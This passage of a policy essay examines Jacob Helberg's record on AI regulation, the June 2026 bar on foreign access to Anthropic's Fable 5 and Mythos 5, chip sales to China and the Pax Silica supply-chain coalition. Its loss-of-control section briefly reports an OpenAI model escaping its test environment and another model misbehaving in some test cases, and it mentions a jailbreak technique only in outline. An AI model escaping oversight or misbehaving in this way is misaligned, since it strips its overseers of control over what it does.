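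The argument is weaker still against Biden's order. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes what Trump repealed as "basic safety reporting requirements". Sacks was warning about a much heavier burden, an "FDA for AI", meaning a regulator like the one that approves medicines. The phrase "red tape" covers both, although waiting for a licence could use up a six-month lead and sending the government safety test results almost certainly could not.

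Helberg has made the same case to Europe while in office. In January 2026 he attacked the European Union's "onerous" rules, especially those on AI, according to Kyiv Post's *US to Europe*. In Brussels that April, he said Europe was building up a technological lag "that will not be reversible in years".

None of this proves that Helberg puts safety second, since he may think that existing law handles the dangers well enough. He said so in 2024, and events in June 2026 tested that view.

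### The bar on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Scientific American explains that Mythos 5 is a closely related version with some safeguards lifted. Three days after the release, the government directed the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

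The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that people who defend computer systems relied on this ability every day. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the government published no evidence to check its account against.

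A month later, Helberg defended the order as protection against cyberattacks. He told Seth that the administration had gone through a process to find "a sensible approach to releasing that technology" that was safe for critical infrastructure and the financial sector. This was a real change from 2024. He was now defending a government that had stopped the sale of an AI product until it was satisfied about the danger, which for about three weeks was much more restrictive than anything in Biden's reporting rules.

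He could say that he has been consistent, because the government used export-control powers it already had. Those powers let officials act, but not necessarily act well. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute, and said this one was neither transparent nor grounded in technical facts. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that an administration that stripped away oversight in January 2025 was by June 2026 "fumbling toward" far more drastic powers. Published rules would let companies plan ahead, which they can't do when a letter arrives on a Friday afternoon without reasons.

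Helberg's tone also changed after his government's did. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", but by May 2026 a new frontier model had led officials to reconsider, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In June Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government review models before release. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the order's aim as reducing cybersecurity risks. The Commerce Department imposed the bar on access, not Helberg's own department, so his defending it does not show whether he would have chosen it himself.

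### Misuse, loss of control and talks with China

Helberg acknowledges misuse risk, the danger that people will use AI to do harm. At an Atlantic Council event in June 2026, he spoke of the "potential benefits" of coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). All three involve people using AI against others.

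Loss-of-control risk is the danger that an AI system will pursue aims its makers did not intend and that they will be unable to stop it. No statement by Helberg about this risk has come to light. He may have unpublished views, so it would be wrong to count him as a sceptic. The order he defended set a restriction based on nationality, which makes sense against foreign hackers but does little about a model that misbehaves for an American user. However, the order was not his, so it does not settle what he thinks about the risk.

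The risk has become much less hypothetical since the commission left it out of its proposal. Besides the OpenAI escape, Prescott cites Anthropic's finding that its latest model misbehaved in at least 1.5 percent of cases. PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in rapidly* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei called that September for the leading companies to slow down, and that Trump rejected calls for greater oversight. At the United Nations, Trump compared worries about AI safety to "hoaxes" and said of AI that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". Helberg does not appear to have commented publicly on the calls for a slowdown.

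Helberg has made no known statement on AI safety talks with China. He came closest in his Atlantic Council remarks, when he said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" and had not yet decided how to coordinate with other countries on specific harms. He spoke of "partners" and did not mention Beijing, so his remarks neither endorse nor rule out talks with China.

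Other officials have gone further. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose a system for warning China about AI incidents. In November Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails", though neither government has given much detail. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that it is also becoming harder for China's own AI industry to treat safety as secondary.

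Helberg's standard for cooperation, "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination", could cover loss of control as well as misuse. A model that leaves its test environment and acts on the open internet can damage computers in any country, even if its makers did not intend it to.

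## From restricting chips to building a coalition

Export controls, which ban sales abroad or require licenses for them, are Washington's most direct way to slow China's progress in AI. But Helberg has spent most of his time in office building up supply among friendly countries. He has also defended selling China a chip more capable than those that earlier rules were meant to block.

### How chip controls work

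Training a large AI model takes so much arithmetic that developers spread it over thousands of specialised chips. Running the model for millions of users takes more of these chips. A country that can't get enough of them trains fewer models and serves fewer people. Washington can restrict the supply because so few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

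In August 2022 the Biden administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its two flagship AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get H100s, and while China was still struggling to make advanced chips itself. The administration issued wider rules in October.

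Those rules covered only chips that exchange data with one another at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China with slower links of 400 and 300, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains. The US government took a year to close the loophole. Gregory Allen, a CSIS researcher, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that China had bought large numbers of H800s in the meantime. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025), he also said that officials had "telegraphed" limits on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, five months before imposing them. Huawei used the time to stockpile enough memory to last for years.

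### What Helberg said before he took office

There is no known statement by Helberg from before October 2025 in favour of chip controls, though he gave so many speeches and interviews in those years that he may well have made one. Bean, in *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, reads *The Wires of War* as arguing that competition with China over advanced computing, AI and their supply chains will shape geopolitics. Someone who believes that would probably favour restricting chips, but this is an inference.

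The China commission did take up the subject while Helberg was a member. At its hearing on 1 February 2024, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supported the Biden rules but said they had gaps. Chinese companies could buy restricted chips on the black market or use them remotely through cloud services, he said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Panelists Call for Tighter Chip Controls, Caution Around Quantum* (2024). His testimony is not evidence of Helberg's own views.

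It would therefore be unfair to accuse Helberg of reversing his position on chips. A better test of his consistency is whether the sales he later defended fit his general argument about China.

### Selling the H200 to China

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The H200 is an improved version of the H100, the chip that officials had hurried to keep out of China in 2022. The administration had also approved two weaker chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

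Helberg defended the H200 decision to foreign reporters the following week. He told them that winning the AI race takes "the best innovation and the most diffusion". He acknowledged that spreading American technology creates more competition, but thought the administration had "struck the right balance", according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. He added that the State Department helps review every licence for advanced chips, including the H200.

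At the Hudson Institute in January 2026, he said that exporting a technology reduces the exporter's lead because more people then have it, but that "exquisite technology that no one uses" doesn't win a race either. He compared AI to app stores, where customers want the one with the most apps. He also said the old security concerns about high-end exports had "not disappeared", and that the administration was looking for technical safeguards against leaks.

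This is a reasonable argument for selling to Japan or the Gulf states, but it works less well for China. A Chinese laboratory that buys H200s will mostly use them to train and run Chinese models, which compete with American ones in Brazil or Indonesia. Those sales raise Nvidia's market share but may lower OpenAI's. Because "diffusion" covers both chips and models, Helberg has to say which matters more if he wants American *systems* to be the world's default.

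Critics of such sales think China needs the chips badly. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who was then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that lifting the controls would be a "huge victory" for China (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*). She said this about ten months before the H200 decision and was discussing an end to all the controls, so her words apply only partly to licensed sales of one chip.

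Opponents of the controls argue that they push China to make its own chips, while sales keep it reliant on American firms. The Congressional Research Service sets out the arguments on both sides. It also notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and that Beijing restricts foreign firms as its own companies catch up, which complicates the case for sales. Janet Egan of CNAS calls it an "illusion" that chip sales can trap China inside the American technology ecosystem. Controls probably help Huawei by giving it customers who would have preferred Nvidia, but Beijing can do the same by telling Chinese companies to buy from Huawei.

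Helberg's two aims are compatible if the United States sells China only a limited number of chips, all well behind its best. America then keeps a lead and Nvidia keeps some revenue. The licence reviews could enforce these limits. But in his published remarks Helberg has not said how far behind the chips must be or how many are too many, so it is hard to tell what balance he thinks the administration has struck. Elsewhere in his December briefings, he promised an edge "so steep, so insurmountable" that no competitor could scale it, according to Decode39's *Undersecretary Helberg explains Pax Silica and the Indo-Pacific AI play*. It is difficult to see how selling H200s to China helps create such an edge.

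Chip controls also leave open another route to strong AI, distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's abilities with far less computing power than the original needed. American companies have complained for some time that Chinese developers distill their models. No statement by Helberg on distillation has come to light, but it complicates his argument because the more customers an American model has around the world, the harder it is to notice the few who are copying it.

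### Three measures of winning

By late January, Helberg had added secure supply chains to innovation and diffusion as a third condition for winning. He argued at the Hudson Institute that secure supply chains support the other two, because a shortage of chips or minerals slows the building of data centres and eventually the development of models.

Each can be measured in principle, by ranking models, counting the countries that run on American systems, or working out what share of each mineral comes from a single supplier. Helberg mentioned "dependency caps", limits on that last share which members would lower over time, but he gave no figures. Improving one measure can also worsen another, as the H200 sales show. His coalition, Pax Silica, mainly aims to secure supply chains.

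### What Pax Silica's members signed

Seven countries signed the founding *Pax Silica Declaration* on 12 December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The declaration is just over a page long. Its signatories say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies", coordinate against dumping, protect sensitive technologies and give trusted partners access to advanced AI. It contains no targets, budget or deadlines, and it does not name China.

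Helberg expected members to agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, because a country that ties its supply chains to another's does not want to learn that a foreign military owns its partner's biggest port. They also needed a common approach to dumping. He described a country, clearly China, that floods the market and sinks the price of a commodity whenever a competitor appears. A new mine or refinery then can't cover its costs, and the old supplier keeps its monopoly.

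Companies are supposed to do the building. Governments remove obstacles and work in groups of two or three to start pilot projects, and the coalition copies the ones that work. Helberg said the members had roughly 76 percent of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity. He seems to have counted Taiwan, which took part in the launch but did not sign.

The coalition grew quickly in 2026. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January. India signed in February, on the last day of its AI summit, which the Carnegie Endowment thought surprisingly soon, and the Philippines followed on 16 April. In June, Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina were among ten new members, and the European Commission signed for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August.

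The EU's signature was something of an achievement for Helberg, who in January had called progress with Brussels "very difficult" and said that the two sides "deeply diverge" on AI and software but agreed about economic security. The declaration was easy to sign, though, because it contained so few obligations.

At the June summit in Washington he launched a separate document, the Declaration on AI Opportunity, which 35 countries signed. The text, which Japan's foreign ministry published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, supports "pro-innovation regulation", cross-border investment and joint exports of AI technology. Signatories are asked to favour a style of regulation, whereas the December declaration was about supply, and a country can sign either one without the other.

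### Land in the Philippines, cargo in Panama

The coalition's first big project is a 4,000-acre industrial zone in New Clark City, on the site of a former American military base about two hours from Manila. It is meant to make parts and materials for American supply chains, including semiconductors and critical minerals. *Trump’s Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project* (Le, 2026) reports that the Philippine government expects up to $70 billion in investment and 200,000 jobs. A summary of Helberg's May 2026 interview on the *No Priors* podcast describes the zone as a "forward deployed industrial base" on land that the State Department holds as diplomatic property. Helberg contrasted the zone, which private companies would run, with the government-built infrastructure of China's Belt and Road programme.

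Many people who live nearby oppose the zone. More than 70 organisations have formed a Network Opposed to Pax Silica, and tens of thousands of Filipinos protested in November 2026. The zone could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, according to government estimates cited in Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026). Human Rights Watch warns that the project could displace hundreds of Indigenous residents and small farmers. The Philippine authority in charge replies that the land is public and lies outside officially recognised ancestral domains, but members of the Aeta Hungey tribe say their families have farmed it for generations, according to The Filipino Post's *Manila’s High-Tech Plans Spark Land Rights Battle* (2026). Officials still hoped to sign a framework agreement by the end of the year. Helberg warns other countries against letting foreign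 powers control their infrastructure, and critics could easily make the same complaint about a zone that is a foreign ministry's diplomatic property on a former foreign base.

His other projects are smaller. In June he told a reporter, "We want tangible projects," and pointed to a manufacturing course developed with Stanford University and a $50 million package for an AI logistics platform in Panama, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). In August the State Department gave applicants eight days to bid on a system in Panama that would check shipments cryptographically and speed trusted cargo through customs. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) that anyone had won the award, or how much of the separate $250 million Pax Silica Fund the government had committed.

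On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration at a retreat that Helberg convened. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden planned to sign later. The declaration supplies the shared definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure that Helberg had asked for in January, and sets up five working groups. Park (2026) reported in the Korean outlet iNews24 that Helberg called it historic because the partners had agreed to treat the security of the technology and the infrastructure behind it as a joint responsibility. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that it creates no treaty obligations. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the group an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading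 the AI supply chain.

### China's hold on rare earths

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, motors and many electronic parts. In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven of them in response to American tariffs, and factories shut down across the developed world, including in the United States. A truce that October restarted exports, but Japan and others still faced shortages, according to *Can the US and its allies break China’s grip on rare earths* (Seth, 2026). Helberg told Seth that the episode had put allies "on alert".

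This is the best evidence for his claim that dependence is dangerous. China did what he had warned a dominant supplier could do, and it worked well enough to bring about a truce.

On *No Priors*, Helberg said that the ores are fairly common but refining capacity is scarce. China subsidises refining heavily, in a market worth only a few billion dollars a year. A market that small is cheap for China to dominate, but also cheap for a group of rich countries to subsidise. He said the administration was negotiating pricing deals with other countries and was "incredibly confident" of solving the price problem before the end of Trump's term. Presumably these deals would guarantee refineries outside China a price high enough to stay in business even if China cut its own. Refineries take years to build, so Beijing will keep much of its leverage for some time whatever the members sign.

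That leverage may also help explain the chip sales. Because China can stop American factories, the US government has a reason to give China some of what it wants. The Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress were uneasy about Trump negotiating export-control terms with Beijing. Helberg defended the H200 decision on other grounds.

### Whether allies want to depend on America

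Many of Helberg's partners have concluded that depending on the United States is risky too. The June 2026 bar on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models came two weeks before his Washington summit, and the EU responded by stressing "digital sovereignty", the aim of having its own AI infrastructure. Helberg called such efforts "backward and counterproductive" and "synchronized mediocrity", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*.

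He has a point about cost, since few countries can afford to train a leading model, and twenty governments that each build a second-rate one will spend a great deal and still fall behind. But in February he had told Congress that "dependency is vulnerability". To be consistent, he has to show that depending on Washington is different from depending on Beijing. The access bar made that harder because it cut off allies as well as adversaries.

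China offers an alternative that Washington cannot cut off, because Chinese companies publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Emily Weinstein, who works at the China commission where Helberg once served, told a CNAS panel in June that China was offering models, and often the infrastructure beneath them, free or at much lower cost. She feared a "Huawei model on steroids", with poorer countries locked into Chinese systems that do not work with American ones. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open models at the margin.

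Weinstein's worry is close to Helberg's own argument about telephone networks, and Helberg could use it to defend his hurry to sign up partners. The AI Opportunity text allows for American open models as well as closed ones, but does not commit anyone to producing them.

Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". The UAE is a member of Pax Silica. Sharaf thought it was in America's interest to deploy its technology around the world. When asked how decisions like the access bar would affect that goal, he said it was "too early to tell".

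Helberg has at times been relaxed about partners that also deal with China. In January he rejected a "purity test" for countries that had done business with China, because "you would quickly run out of friends", and promised to "trust but verify" through strict safeguards. He also said minerals were much less sensitive than chip-making, so the United States could work with countries that were on good terms with Beijing. By August the State Department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI statement to choose between the American coalition and a Chinese one, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). If the department sends it, countries like the UAE will find it much harder to work with both sides, and some may decide that the United States asks too much.

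At the Hudson Institute, a Politico reporter asked Helberg whether Trump's erratic foreign policy was alienating allies. He answered "absolutely not", saying that foreign leaders admired the president and that tariffs were "probably our biggest source of leverage". Tariffs may well explain why some governments signed so quickly, but they also give those governments a reason to look for other suppliers.
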